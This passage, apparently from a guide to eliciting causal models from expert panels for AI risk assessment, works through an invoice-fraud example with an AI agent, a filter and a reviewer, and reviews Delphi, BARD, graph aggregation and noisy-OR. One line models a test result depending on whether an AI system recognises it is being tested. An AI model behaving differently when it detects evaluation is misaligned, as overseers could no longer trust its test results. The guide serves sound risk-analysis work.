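| Through which intermediate step? | Does anyone do something to the filter when the queue is long? | Surplus arrows and places to intervene |
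| What could defeat both safeguards? | What would make the filter and the reviewer fail in the same week? | Missing common causes |

The first question works better if it asks whether the company would pay more forgeries, fewer or the same number after removing a safeguard. Asking whether one part would still work without another suits a lamp, where each part usually depends on the one before, but it works badly for backup safeguards. If the company removed the reviewer, the filter and the agent would still stop most forgeries, so an expert might say that the company would still be protected, and the analyst would leave out a real arrow.

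People often have only a sketchy idea of how something works and don't notice the gaps, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Asking for a mechanism can expose the gaps, and it can also reveal an intermediate step that the company can prevent. Suppose a clerk explains that when the queue gets long, somebody loosens the filter's settings to keep invoices moving. If the company locked the settings and the filter missed 10% of forgeries every week, the company would pay 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.18, or 0.54%, of forgeries instead of 2.04%. This assumes that locking the settings doesn't lengthen the reviewer's queue, so the facilitator should ask about that too.

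Questions about intermediate steps also guard against a mistake that Ambuehl and colleagues found in several experiments. When X affects Z only through Y, people often believe that X also affects Z directly. Tatlidil and colleagues handled this by deleting a direct arrow whenever a longer path joined the same two parts. That works for household objects but would be wrong wherever a cause acts both directly and through an intermediate step.

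The question about pairs of safeguards is the one most likely to have helped the fraud investigator. Three safeguards make three pairs and six make 15, so the facilitator has time to ask about every pair. If the expert has no answer, the facilitator can ask what the two safeguards have in common, such as staff, a supplier database, a software vendor, or an attacker who has studied both.

Wilkerson and Smith add a way to check the arrows that the expert left out. In their example, a model of food insecurity in American neighbourhoods, one missing arrow implied that income and government benefits were unrelated. The modeller would therefore ask whether knowing a neighbourhood's income told the expert anything about its level of benefits. They suggest that the question might remind the expert that income determines who is eligible. In the invoice case, the facilitator could ask, "If you already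 knew it was a busy week, would hearing that the filter had missed a forgery make you more worried about the reviewer?" The right answer here is no. An expert who said yes, perhaps because a skilful forgery fools both the filter and the reviewer, would be proposing another common cause.

### Errors to listen for

Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) describe in *DoWhy* what they learned from users of their open-source causal analysis software. Experts often had trouble deciding which factors to include in a graph and how detailed to make it, and some confused correlation with cause.

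That confusion can be hard to detect because the resulting model may fit the past perfectly. The auditor's test forgeries showed that the reviewer misses 34% of those the filter missed. Suppose the auditor then draws an arrow from the filter to the reviewer. The resulting model correctly puts the present risk at 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.34 = 2.04%, but it wrongly predicts 10.2% if the filter is switched off. The investigator who forgot busy weeks would have correctly predicted 5.4%. An expert can therefore be right about the present risk and wrong about a change to the safeguards, or the other way round. Asking "If we switched the filter off in a week chosen at random, would the reviewer do any worse?" would probably have prevented the auditor's error.

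Reversed arrows cause similar trouble. Suppose that months with more reviewers on duty also have more forgeries, because managers bring in reviewers when forgeries increase. If an expert drew the arrow from reviewers to forgeries, the model would imply that dismissing reviewers reduces forgeries. Either direction can fit the same records, because Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) always equals Pr(B) × Pr(A | B), so the mistake can't be found from the probabilities. It usually helps to ask the expert which came first and to lay out the variables from left to right in order of time.

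Vague variables are harder to notice because everyone thinks they understand them. Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, advise researchers to write "years of schooling" rather than "education". "Busy week" is also vague. One expert may mean the busiest fifth of the year and another only the last week of each quarter, so they would give different miss rates without disagreeing. The company could define a busy week as one with more than 300 invoices per reviewer. A good test is to ask how someone would find out whether a particular week last March was busy.

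Sometimes an expert cannot say whether an arrow exists but can still rule something out. Sharma and colleagues suggest accepting statements such as "extra work never makes the reviewer more accurate" as constraints. They also suggest eliciting only the part of the graph needed for the decision.

### The four phases of Rodrigues and colleagues

Health researchers have written some of the most practical advice on organising this work. Rodrigues and colleagues wanted to study online consultations in English general practice, and asked patients, doctors, managers and others to help draw the graphs. Their procedure has four phases:

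1. In *brainstorming*, participants agree on what the intervention is, name its possible outcomes, and add the factors that influence who receives it.
2. In *refinement*, they concentrate on one outcome. They start with a graph in which every variable has an arrow to every later one, and remove the arrows they think are wrong.
3. In *exposition*, the research team shows them a graph based on the published literature and asks what is missing or mistaken.
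4. In *reconciliation*, the team combines the graphs and sends the result back for comment.

An expert who starts with all the arrows has to decide which ones to remove. The full invoice graph has ten arrows and the correct one has five, so the expert must remove five, and the facilitator can write down a reason for each removal. Later readers will know that any missing arrow was removed deliberately.

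The workshop was too short to finish the graphs. Twenty participants met online for two and a half hours, including two half-hour sessions in small groups, but did not have time to go through the arrows. The researchers finished the graphs themselves and emailed them out, along with the literature-based graphs they had meant to discuss at the workshop.

Comparing the two sources was still worthwhile. For one outcome, the use of hospital services, the final graph contained 15 common causes. Seven were in both the participants' graph and the researchers'. Two came only from the participants (patients' command of English and their digital skills), and six came only from the researchers, including the number of patients per provider. A panel that includes practitioners can therefore overlook workload, so a graph based on the literature is a useful check.

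*Building causal models in pain research* (De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues, 2025) used the same phases, with some changes, to study thinking skills and chronic pain. Participants wrote down their ideas alone before discussing them. Researchers and people living with pain met separately so everyone would feel free to speak. The researchers also grouped related variables, such as age, education and first language, into *super-nodes* to keep the graph readable. Eight researchers needed two half-days to build their graph, after a half-day of training and a refresher course.

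When De Paepe and colleagues were unsure about an arrow, they kept it, because removing an arrow is the stronger assumption. This suited their purpose of deciding which variables to control for in a large health dataset. The rule makes more work when experts have to supply the probabilities, since the invoice graph with all ten arrows would need 31 probabilities instead of six.

A compromise is to record how sure the expert is of each arrow. In *Investigating the validity of structure learning algorithms in identifying risk factors*, Zahoor, Constantinou and colleagues (2024) asked a clinical expert to sort the arrows among 22 variables related to diabetes into three levels of confidence. The graph had 37 arrows at high confidence, 51 with the moderate-confidence arrows added, and 56 with all three levels. A risk panel could start with the high-confidence arrows and then check whether adding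 any of the less certain ones would change the decision.

### Reusing parts of graphs

Many AI systems have similar safeguards, so a facilitator can keep a collection of small, reusable graph fragments. One fragment might have an arrow from workload to each of two human or automated checks. Another might show a test result depending on what the system would really do and on whether it recognises the test. The arrows are more likely to carry over to a new company than the probabilities, which the new panel would have to supply. Rodrigues and colleagues also point to two public databases of published causal graphs that participants can consult for examples.

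Fragments save time and make some omissions less likely, but they can also lead an expert to see a familiar pattern where there isn't one. It is safer to introduce them as a checklist after the expert has given an unprompted account.

### Fitting the model to the expert's description

So far the facilitator has steered the experts towards a Bayesian network. Wilkerson and Smith argue that this can distort what experts believe, and that the modeller should choose the type of model after hearing them describe the process in their own words. If they talk about quantities that influence one another at a single point in time, a Bayesian network fits well. If they tell a story in which each event opens up different possibilities, an event tree may be closer to what they mean. If they talk about how this year's change affects next year's, the variables should probably be time series.

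In their food example, the experts said that low income leads to food insecurity, which leads to poor health. One of them added that ill people have medical bills and so less money for food. This creates a loop, so the modeller has to ignore the remark, copy the graph for successive periods, or use a hybrid graph with an undirected link between health and income. Ignoring the remark is easiest, but it discards something the expert knows.

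The form should also match the changes the client is considering. Wilkerson and Smith treat all government benefits as one variable if a policymaker would raise them together, but make school meals a separate variable if that programme might change on its own. They also warn that expert groups tend to discuss only what somebody already measures, and may overlook underlying causes.

Tailoring the form of the model to each expert can mean developing a new kind of model, which takes work and mathematical skill. It also makes experts harder to compare when one has produced a tree and another a set of time series. A reasonable approach is to let each expert use whatever form comes naturally during the interview, translate the results into a common form afterwards, and ask the expert whether the translation lost anything. For instance, a clerk who explains how the queue grows through the last week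 of the month might accept "busy week" as a summary or might insist that the day matters.

### Letting a program choose the next question

With dozens of variables, no expert has time to consider every pair. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, describe a program that chooses which pair the expert should judge next. It starts with a large collection of candidate graphs, usually derived from data, and weights each by its plausibility. For any pair of variables, each candidate implies how likely the expert is to report an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. After each answer, the program gives more weight to the candidates that fit it and chooses another pair. Occasionally it discards weak candidates and tries small changes to the strong ones.

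The program scores a possible question by its *expected information gain*:

gain = *H*(average of the candidates' predictions) − average of *H*(each candidate's prediction).

*H* is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is, from zero for a certainty to one bit for a fair coin flip. Suppose two invoice graphs are equally plausible, and only one has an arrow from busy week to agent accepts. If the expert is certain to answer correctly when asked about that arrow, each graph predicts a definite answer but their average is an even split, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the expert is right nine times in ten, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the expert is guessing, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. A program that looked only for the least predictable answer would rate the three cases equally, and could waste an interview on questions the expert cannot answer.

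Bonilla and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs with 20 variables, on a network of 11 proteins in human immune cells, and on 50 genes. No human experts took part. A program generated the answers from a reference graph, with some errors added, and the researchers judged the results against the same graph, so it is unsurprising that the graphs improved. On the proteins, 40 questions removed about 14 errors (missing, extra or reversed arrows), but 11 proteins make only 55 pairs, so asking about every pair would not have taken many more questions.

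The program generally did better than methods that chose questions at random or asked about the most uncertain arrow. On the genes, a fixed list of questions did about as well at first, and the program was clearly ahead only after 100 questions or more. It also remained competitive when the simulated experts were biased towards one direction, often abstained, or made many more mistakes than it assumed. The tests did not cover experts who deliberately mislead, and Bonilla and colleagues note that real experts may share the same errors.

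An AI risk panel will often have no data to derive candidate graphs from, but the program can start from any collection of graphs, such as the first drafts from several interviews. It would then ask the next expert about the arrows on which those drafts disagree. The program is little help with the invoice model, where a facilitator can easily ask about all ten pairs. It also covers only variables already on the list and doesn't model hidden common causes, so it would never have asked the fraud investigator about busy weeks.

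## Reconciling experts who draw different graphs

After several interviews, the facilitator has several graphs. In the invoice case, the fraud investigator's graph leaves out busy weeks, the clerk's includes them, and the auditor's has an arrow from the filter to the reviewer. The facilitator can ask the experts to compare their reasons, combine the graphs by a formal rule, or keep them all and see how much the resulting answers differ.

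### The Delphi method

The best-known way to compare reasons is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer separately, a facilitator sends round a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and the experts then revise their answers. There are rarely more than three rounds. The method comes from Project Delphi, which the RAND Corporation began for the US Air Force in the early 1950s. The experts never meet. In ordinary meetings, according to *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment* (Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues, 2016), dominant personalities swayed the rest, people wanted their colleagues' approval, and few would give up an opinion they had stated in public.

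Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds, but that only helps if they change in the right direction. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, point out that a group improves when the people further from the truth move more than those closer to it. The feedback therefore has to help panellists judge where the truth lies. Bolger and Wright doubt that confidence is a good guide, since it may only reflect status, and recommend collecting detailed reasons and feeding those back instead. They also note that people usually give too much weight to their own opinions and too little to other people's, so the facilitator may have to press panellists to consider each reason properly.

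Suppose five experts draw the invoice graph and only the clerk includes busy weeks, with an arrow to the filter. The clerk's reason is that somebody loosens the filter's settings when the queue gets long, and if the facilitator reports this, the other four experts can check it. Reporting only that one expert in five drew the arrow would put pressure on the clerk to give way.

### A Delphi study of tuberculosis

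Researchers have used Delphi studies on subjects from internet banking to AI risk. They often use them to obtain numbers, and variants such as the IDEA protocol exist for that purpose. The method needs more adaptation for eliciting graphs. Nicholson and colleagues tried this online with eight health experts, for a model for deciding how Australia should test migrants for tuberculosis. With help from one of the experts, the modellers chose eight variables, such as the migrant's age, region of origin and blood test result. Eight variables make 56 possible arrows, counting each direction separately. The modellers sorted the variables into four tiers by time and excluded arrows from later tiers to earlier ones, such as from future illness to present age, which left 34 questions.

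The experts first practised on a toy problem about wet grass. They then answered the real questions alone and could add comments explaining their answers. In a second round they saw everyone's answers and comments, discussed them and revised their own answers. The modellers scored each arrow on the final answers, adding one for each yes and subtracting one for each no, and kept the arrows that scored at least three. If all eight experts answer, an arrow needs at least six yeses. Many other positive thresholds gave a similar or identical graph.

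Exchanging reasons helped with one arrow the modellers had not expected, from age to the blood test result. Several experts commented that the test is less reliable in the young and the old. After reading this, one expert who had said there was no link changed their answer, and another still said there was none but was less confident.

However, the vote also removed a clearly correct arrow, from the decision to do a blood test to the test's result. Some experts had apparently overlooked that "no result" was one of the possible values. One wrote, "decision doesn't change the outcome, it's like schrodingers cat". Others replied that nobody can get a result without a test, but they were outnumbered, and the modellers restored the arrow themselves.

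There was no correct graph to compare the result with, so the closest substitute was a larger model of the same problem, which one of the researchers had been building through ordinary interviews. After the modellers removed the variables that only the larger model contained, the two graphs averaged 12 arrows each and differed by eight. Nicholson and colleagues could easily explain five of the differences. Two of these arose because the larger model included the migrant's refugee status as a common cause of present and future infection. The Delphi panel could not vote for this variable because it was not on their list, though it isn't clear that it was needed.

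### BARD step by step

Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, cite a review in which Delphi panels generally did better than groups that talked freely, and better than the average of the experts' first answers. That evidence came from short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, and nobody had tested the method on complex reasoning problems. BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is web software that applies it to whole Bayesian networks. Researchers in Australia and Britain developed it for intelligence analysts who have little or no training in such networks, with money from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. A team has one facilitator and several analysts, who normally work under pseudonyms. There are six steps:

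1. *Explore the problem.* The analysts list the possible answers and the most relevant evidence.
2. *Choose variables.* They turn these into variables with defined values, beginning with the ones the question is about, and can record a reason for each.
3. *Draw the structure.* They connect the variables with arrows.
4. *Enter the parameters.* They fill in the probability tables, using percentages or standard phrases such as "very likely", which means 80% to 95%.
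5. *Explore the network.* They set some variables to particular values and see how the others change. A surprising result can reveal a wrong number or a missing arrow.
6. *Write the report.* They explain the answer, with a template and some automatically generated text to help, and rate one another's reports out of ten.

At each step, analysts must publish their own attempt before they can see anyone else's or join the discussion. They can then revise it, copy parts of a colleague's work or return to an earlier step. The facilitator puts together a group version by combining several analysts' work or adopting one analyst's. Facilitators should add as little of their own as possible, but they have the final say.

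In a classic Delphi study, everyone waits for the facilitator's summary at the end of each round. Nicholson and colleagues found this far too slow for BARD's six steps, so they let analysts see each other's work as soon as it is published, accepting that this may bring back some of the social pressure Delphi was meant to remove. An AI risk panel could follow the same sequence without the software. The facilitator would collect private graphs, circulate them with reasons, invite revisions, and then ask the panel to test a combined graph on specific cases, such as a busy week with the filter switched off.

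### What the BARD experiments measured

In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020), Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues tested a version of BARD for individuals. In a London laboratory, 29 people used it to solve three probability problems, while 30 others worked with general advice about reasoning and a blank Word document. Raters gave the BARD users' written reports 48% of the marks on average and the others' 32%. The gap, measured as *Glass's delta* (the difference between the averages divided by the control group's standard deviation), was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.17. On the questions the problems explicitly asked, the scores were 48% and 20%, a delta of 1.62. The BARD users had up to 3.5 hours for training, compared with 1.5 hours for the others, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

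In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested the full team version over five weeks. They randomly assigned 198 people to BARD teams and 58 to work alone with Google's office software and some pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. By the last week, 105 of the 198 team members and 28 of the 58 individuals were still completing the tasks. In their overview, Nicholson and colleagues instead report 145 finishers out of 198 in the teams and 23 out of 44 working alone. The 44 and 23 match the numbers of individuals in the analyses of the first and last problems, but the 145 does not match the attendance figures in the original report.

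The teams did better on all three problems, with deltas of 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4. But as Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment compared groups with individuals, so it cannot separate the effect of BARD from the effect of having more people, which could be large. The BARD teams had about five active members. If five people each wrote a report alone and always submitted the best one, it would score on average about 1.16 standard deviations above one person's report, assuming the scores followed a bell curve. Real teams wouldn't always recognise their best report, but having more people could still explain much of the 1.4 delta.

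Comparing Korb and colleagues' experiment on teams with Cruz and colleagues' experiment on individuals provides little evidence about teamwork. Korb and colleagues think that working in groups helped, because their average delta of 1.7 was twice the delta for individuals. But their delta was larger mainly because their control group did much worse, earning 17% of the marks compared with 32% in the other experiment. Their teams earned 41%, less than the 48% that individuals with BARD earned on a similar set of problems. The two experiments also recruited and paid people differently, and only the earlier one took place in a laboratory.

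Neither experiment closely resembles a risk assessment. The team experiment's problems supplied the probabilities and had correct answers, and the raters marked reports rather than graphs. Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues studied graphs directly in *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*. People with a little training each drew graphs for two problems. They then saw six other graphs for each problem, rated them on a seven-point scale, and revised their own if they wished. Measured against a correct graph, the top-rated graphs showed a large average improvement over the first attempts, and the revised graphs showed a medium one. Rating also seemed quicker and easier than revising, but it cannot produce a graph that nobody has drawn, so Bolger and colleagues recommend doing both.

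According to Korb and colleagues, earlier participants rather than a live group had drawn the six graphs, and the researchers had selected which to show. Participants also chose their variables from a list. The experiment is good evidence that people can recognise a better graph, but a real panel has to produce that graph first and may have to think of variables that aren't on any list.

### Agreement without accuracy

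Delphi feedback often brings experts' answers closer together whether or not they are right. In the tuberculosis study, the experts' probabilities were closer in the second round than in the first on all but one question. On a question about a young child with an untreated latent infection, the first answers varied widely even though the experts generally reported medium or high confidence. In the second round the variation disappeared. Nicholson and colleagues had no correct answer to compare with, so the experts may have learned from each other or just conformed to the group.

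Bolger and Wright warn that consensus strongly influences a Delphi panel's final answer and can make it less accurate when a minority is right. Causal graphs are especially vulnerable to this because often only one person knows about a common cause. If four panellists persuade the clerk to leave out busy weeks, the panel will agree on 1.08%, a wrong figure that will look better supported because everyone agrees on it.

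One precaution is to keep the first-round graphs and require a reason, not just a majority, for deleting an arrow. Another is to let experts answer "don't know" and count that answer as zero, because a fraud investigator who has never worked in an accounts department, for example, has no basis for voting against the clerk's arrows.

### Voting on arrows

Voting can fail even when every expert is well informed. Suppose three experts consider how the reviewer's trust in the agent, care in checking, and number of errors found affect each other.

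| Expert | Graph |
|---|---|
| 1 | trust → checking → errors found |
| 2 | checking → errors found → trust |
| 3 | errors found → trust → checking |

Keeping each arrow that a majority of experts drew can produce a loop even when no expert drew one. Experts 1 and 3 draw an arrow from trust to checking, experts 1 and 2 draw one from checking to errors found, and experts 2 and 3 draw one from errors found to trust. Two of the three experts draw each arrow, so the majority graph includes all three arrows, which form a loop. The same thing can happen in elections, where a majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

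All three experts may be right here, because they may be describing the same cycle from different starting points. The facilitator can keep all three arrows and avoid the loop by dating the variables month by month, as described earlier, so that the errors found in March affect trust in April. The company can then predict that if it planted test forgeries in March, the reviewer would find more errors, trust the agent less in April and check more carefully. Monthly periods may be too long, though. If finding a forgery in the morning makes the reviewer more careful that afternoon, the graph would still need a loop within each month.

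Dates don't help if the experts really disagree, for example if one thinks trust has no effect on checking because the procedure fixes how long each check takes. The facilitator could then require more than a simple majority for each arrow. If each arrow needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the experts, the combined graph can't contain a loop of *k* arrows, because at least one expert would have had to draw the whole loop. Support must exceed two-thirds to rule out loops of three arrows, and 80% to rule out loops of five, the longest possible in the invoice graph. With the 80% threshold, a panel of five would have to be unanimous, so one investigator's no vote could remove busy weeks from the graph.

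Sorting the variables by time first allows a lower threshold for accepting an arrow. In the tuberculosis study, no tier had more than three variables and arrows could not run back to an earlier tier, so no loop could have more than three arrows. Requiring six of the eight experts (75%) to agree on each arrow was enough to prevent loops.

### An impossibility result

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, investigated whether any rule for combining causal graphs avoids such problems. They set out several reasonable-looking conditions and proved that no rule can satisfy them all. A small case with three experts shows how conditions of this kind conflict. Suppose we want a rule with these properties:

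- It works for any loop-free graphs that the experts might draw.
- The combined graph never has a loop.
- Whether an arrow goes in depends only on the votes about that arrow. The standard is the same for every arrow and favours neither yes nor no, so if every expert switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Every expert's vote counts equally.

Since the votes count equally, only the number of yeses matters. When the experts are split, only two rules favour neither side. The first is majority voting, which includes an arrow with two yeses, leaves out an arrow with one, and gave the loop above. The second does the opposite, including an arrow with one yes and leaving out an arrow with two. If expert 1 draws only trust → checking, expert 2 only checking → errors found, and expert 3 only errors found → trust, each arrow has one yes, so the second rule includes all three. Both rules can therefore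 produce a loop, so no rule has all four properties.

A facilitator therefore has to give up at least one of them. Requiring unanimity prevents loops but favours leaving arrows out. Letting one person decide gives up equal votes. Asking the panel to agree on an order in time before anyone draws arrows restricts which graphs the experts may submit. This is probably the smallest concession for an AI risk panel, since people who disagree about causes can often agree about what happens first.

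### Merging models that fit together

Experts may also draw different graphs because they know about different parts of the system. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) shows how to merge the experts' models without a vote. In these models, each variable that has causes has an equation that gives its value for every combination of the causes' values. Roughly, two models are *compatible* if they agree on how each shared variable depends on the other shared variables, even if one includes intermediate steps that the other omits. For each shared variable, the merged model uses the equation from the more detailed model, which is called *dominant* for that variable.

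Suppose a clerk and an engineer are discussing one type of forgery. The clerk says that somebody loosens the filter's settings in busy weeks, and that the filter misses this type when the settings are loose. The engineer doesn't mention the settings, but says that the filter misses it in busy weeks and catches it in others, and that the agent accepts it when running an old version of its software. The two agree on how busy weeks affect the filter, and the clerk's model is dominant there because it includes the settings. The merged graph has one path from busy week through loose settings to filter misses, and an arrow from old version to agent accepts. The company can now work out the combined effect of locking the settings and updating the agent, which it could not have done with either model alone.

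If the engineer had said that the filter also catches this type in busy weeks, the models would be incompatible. Alrajeh and colleagues found that models of real problems are often incompatible by this strict standard. They therefore offer looser definitions and a way to split models so that the policymaker can merge the parts that agree and isolate the disagreement. They prove that any conclusion that holds in either of two compatible models also holds in the merged one. Wrong conclusions carry over too, so a merged model still needs checking.

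*Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2018) extends the approach to experts who disagree because one of them never considered a cause. The method records which possible causes each expert considered for each variable, including those the expert rejected. Expert 1 *can explain* expert 2's view of a variable if both experts agree on its possible values, expert 1 considered every cause that expert 2 did, and anything expert 2 predicts also happens in expert 1's model in some circumstances. If so, the method uses expert 1's equation for that variable.

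Their example has two scientists studying a chemical reaction between substances A and B. The first says the reaction needs a total of at least nine units in freezing conditions, five in cool ones and four in hot ones. The second never considered whether temperature affects the reaction, and says it always needs five. The first can explain this figure, because five is right in cool conditions. But only the second considered how temperature affects the production of B, and knows that freezing adds two units. The combined model should therefore use the first scientist's account of the reaction and the second's account of the production of B.

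The combination can change the conclusion. In this example, there are at most three units of A and three of B, and freezing adds two more of B. The total in freezing conditions is therefore at most eight, so the reaction doesn't happen. Anyone relying on the second scientist alone would have expected freezing to help.

A facilitator can use this idea without the mathematics by asking, for each missing arrow, whether the expert rejected it or never thought of it. The fraud investigator never thought about workload and so has not contradicted the clerk, but an engineer who had compared the filter's records in busy and quiet weeks and found no difference would be contradicting the clerk. The method favours whoever lists the most causes, so the facilitator still has to ask for a mechanism and some evidence. Otherwise, someone who claimed that the reviewer misses more forgeries at full moon, and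 agreed with everyone else about other nights, could "explain" the whole panel.

### Pooling answers from a crowd

The methods so far assume a small panel whose members can each describe a good part of the system. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue for collecting fragments of causal knowledge from many people. They cite a study that built a network of 394 variables from the judgements of roughly 100 participants. In their own pilot, 20 people judged pairs of variables from a standard eight-variable, eight-arrow network about lung disease without seeing the correct graph. Some participants gave strong answers to almost everything, while others varied from question to question. Participants also agreed much more on some questions than on others.

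Lin and colleagues describe two ways to combine such answers. The analyst can work out a graph for each person and then combine the graphs. This is simpler, but turning hesitant answers into a definite graph may discard information about how unsure each person was. Alternatively, the analyst can fit one statistical model to all the answers, estimating the graph, the difficulty of each question and the reliability of each person together. This makes better use of people who know only a small part of the system, but it requires estimating much more.

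A typical risk panel is probably too small for the second method. If eight experts judged all ten pairs in the invoice graph, the analyst would have only 80 answers from which to estimate the graph, each expert's reliability and each pair's difficulty. With so few experts, the analyst would do better to measure reliability separately, using questions with known answers.

A bigger crowd also doesn't remove mistakes that most of its members share. Lin and colleagues suggest looking for inconsistent answers, repeating questions, and asking what would happen after an intervention. These checks can identify careless participants, but people who consistently apply the same false belief would pass them.

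### Keeping rival graphs

If the experts still disagree after discussion, the facilitator doesn't have to choose one graph. Alrajeh and colleagues give each reasonable way of combining the experts' models a probability that depends on how reliable those experts seem, and then calculate how likely an intervention is to work. Even without such probabilities, the facilitator can calculate the answer from each graph and see whether the disagreement matters. These are the shares of forgeries paid according to the three invoice graphs:

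| Graph | All checks in place | Filter removed | Reviewer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator: no link between filter and reviewer | 1.08% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| Clerk: busy weeks affect both | 2.04% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| Auditor: the filter's misses affect the reviewer | 2.04% | 10.2% | 6.0% |

On all three graphs, the company pays fewer than 3% of forgeries, so it doesn't need to settle the argument if that is all it wants to know. The argument does matter if the company wants to know which check is worth more, because it is the filter on the auditor's graph and the reviewer on the other two.

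Averaging would hide this disagreement. Suppose the facilitator gives the investigator's graph a weight of 20%, the clerk's 50% and the auditor's 30%. The average for removing the filter is 6.84%, compared with 6.0% for removing the reviewer, so the filter appears to be worth more, even though the investigator's and clerk's graphs, with 70% of the weight, imply the opposite. The average is the right figure for a company that has to decide today and cares only about the expected number of forgeries paid. But a company that sees the range from 5.4% to 10.2% has a reason to find out who is right before deciding.

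Sorting the auditor's test forgeries into busy and quiet weeks could show which graph is right. If the clerk's graph is right, the reviewer will miss half of the forgeries in busy weeks, whether or not the filter missed them. If the auditor's graph is right, the reviewer will miss 34% of the forgeries that the filter missed and 14% of those that it caught, in busy and quiet weeks alike.

Each disputed arrow can double the number of rival graphs, so five allow up to 32 graphs and ten allow up to 1,024. A facilitator can reduce the number by discarding arrows that don't affect the answer. It is safer to test for this by starting with all the disputed arrows in place and removing them one at a time than by adding them one at a time to the simplest graph, because some arrows change the answer only in combination. In the invoice case, adding only the arrow from busy week to the filter leaves the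 investigator's 1.08% unchanged, and so does adding only the arrow from busy week to the reviewer. A facilitator who tested them this way would discard both, although together they raise the figure to 2.04%. Starting with both in place, the facilitator would keep them, because removing either one brings the figure back down to 1.08%.

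## Eliciting the probabilities

Each graph needs probabilities before anyone can calculate a risk from it, whether the panel has settled on one graph or kept several. The facilitator has to ask few enough questions for busy experts to answer carefully, and find out how unsure they are as well as what they think.

### Probability tables and the noisy-OR rule

A full probability table needs 2ᵏ entries for *k* yes-or-no causes. Five causes need 32, many of them for combinations that no expert has ever seen. The *noisy-OR* rule reduces the number to *k* + 1, or six for five causes. The expert estimates each cause's strength, which is the probability that it would produce the effect by itself, and a background rate for everything the graph leaves out.

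Suppose the panel adds a variable for whether a forger knows who approves the company's invoices. A former employee might tell the forger (strength 0.3), or somebody might hack a supplier's mailbox (strength 0.5). The background rate is 0.01. If both things have happened, the forger stays ignorant only if both fail to reveal the name and nothing else reveals it either, so the probability that the forger knows is

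1 − 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The rule assumes that the causes act independently, meaning that the presence of one doesn't affect whether another succeeds. They don't have to *occur* independently, because the graph can represent a link between them with a common cause. The assumption fails if the causes face the same obstacle. If the company changes its approvers every month, both leaks may be out of date together, and the true figure will be closer to 0.5. It also fails if the effect needs several causes at once. The invoice company pays a forgery only when all three checks fail, so each failure alone has a strength of zero, and noisy-OR would wrongly imply that three failures together are harmless. The rule also can't represent a cause that makes the effect less likely, such as a safeguard. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* reports that causes seldom act independently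 in the networks it covers, many of which are for defence.

A facilitator can test the assumption by asking directly about one or two combinations. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, made a similar comparison between noisy-OR and the answers of a plant pathologist who diagnosed root disease in apple trees. The pathologist had put the chance of late-season growth at 0.6 after a warm autumn, 0.8 after late pruning and 0.9 after both. From the first two answers and a background rate of 0.1, noisy-OR gives 0.91 for both. For one symptom, noisy-OR needed five answers instead of 18, and its results differed from the pathologist's own figures by at most 0.15. The comparison shows that noisy-OR can reproduce an expert's judgement, but it doesn't show whether that judgement was right.

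The pathologist's 0.6 and 0.8 in the apple example already included the background rate, so Henrion divides each (1 − strength) by (1 − background rate) before multiplying. In the forger example, this correction makes almost no difference, but if the background rate were 0.2, the result would be 0.56 with the correction and 0.72 without it. The facilitator should ask "How likely is it if only the mailbox has been hacked?" and then correct the answers, since few experts can subtract the background rate in their heads.

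Leaving out the background rate can matter more. Murray and colleagues set it to zero in their method for simplicity, though they acknowledge there may be other paths to harm. If each of the two leaks has happened independently at 2% of companies, the forger knows the approver's name at 2.6% of companies with the background rate and 1.6% without it.

### The four questions of the IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a form of Delphi designed for numbers. In the version that Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, the experts first investigate alone, using any sources they like, and answer four questions about each quantity:

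1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

For example, the facilitator might ask how many of 100 forged invoices the agent will accept. An expert might answer with a best guess of 30, a range of 20 to 50, and 60% confidence. Asking for "plausible" limits discourages people from giving useless ones such as 0 and 100. The guide asks for at least 50% confidence, because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range, which people rarely believe. For a one-off event, such as the company paying any forgery this year, the guide drops the fourth question, because people struggle to say how confident they are in a probability.

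Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales their ranges to a common one. If *B* is the best guess, *L* and *U* the lowest and highest values, *C* the expert's confidence and *S* the common level, the new limits are

*B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C* and *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

At a common level of 90%, the expert's range stretches by a factor of 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 0.30 − 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 and the upper limit 0.30 + 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.60.

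This rough method can produce impossible limits, such as a negative probability, which the analyst must cut off at zero. It also widens the range too little if the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve. Going from 60% to 90% would then require a factor of about 1.95, and a range stretched by 1.5 would contain the truth only about 79% of the time. Hemming and colleagues use rescaling mainly so that experts can compare their answers on one chart, and tell them to change any limit that no longer reflects their beliefs.

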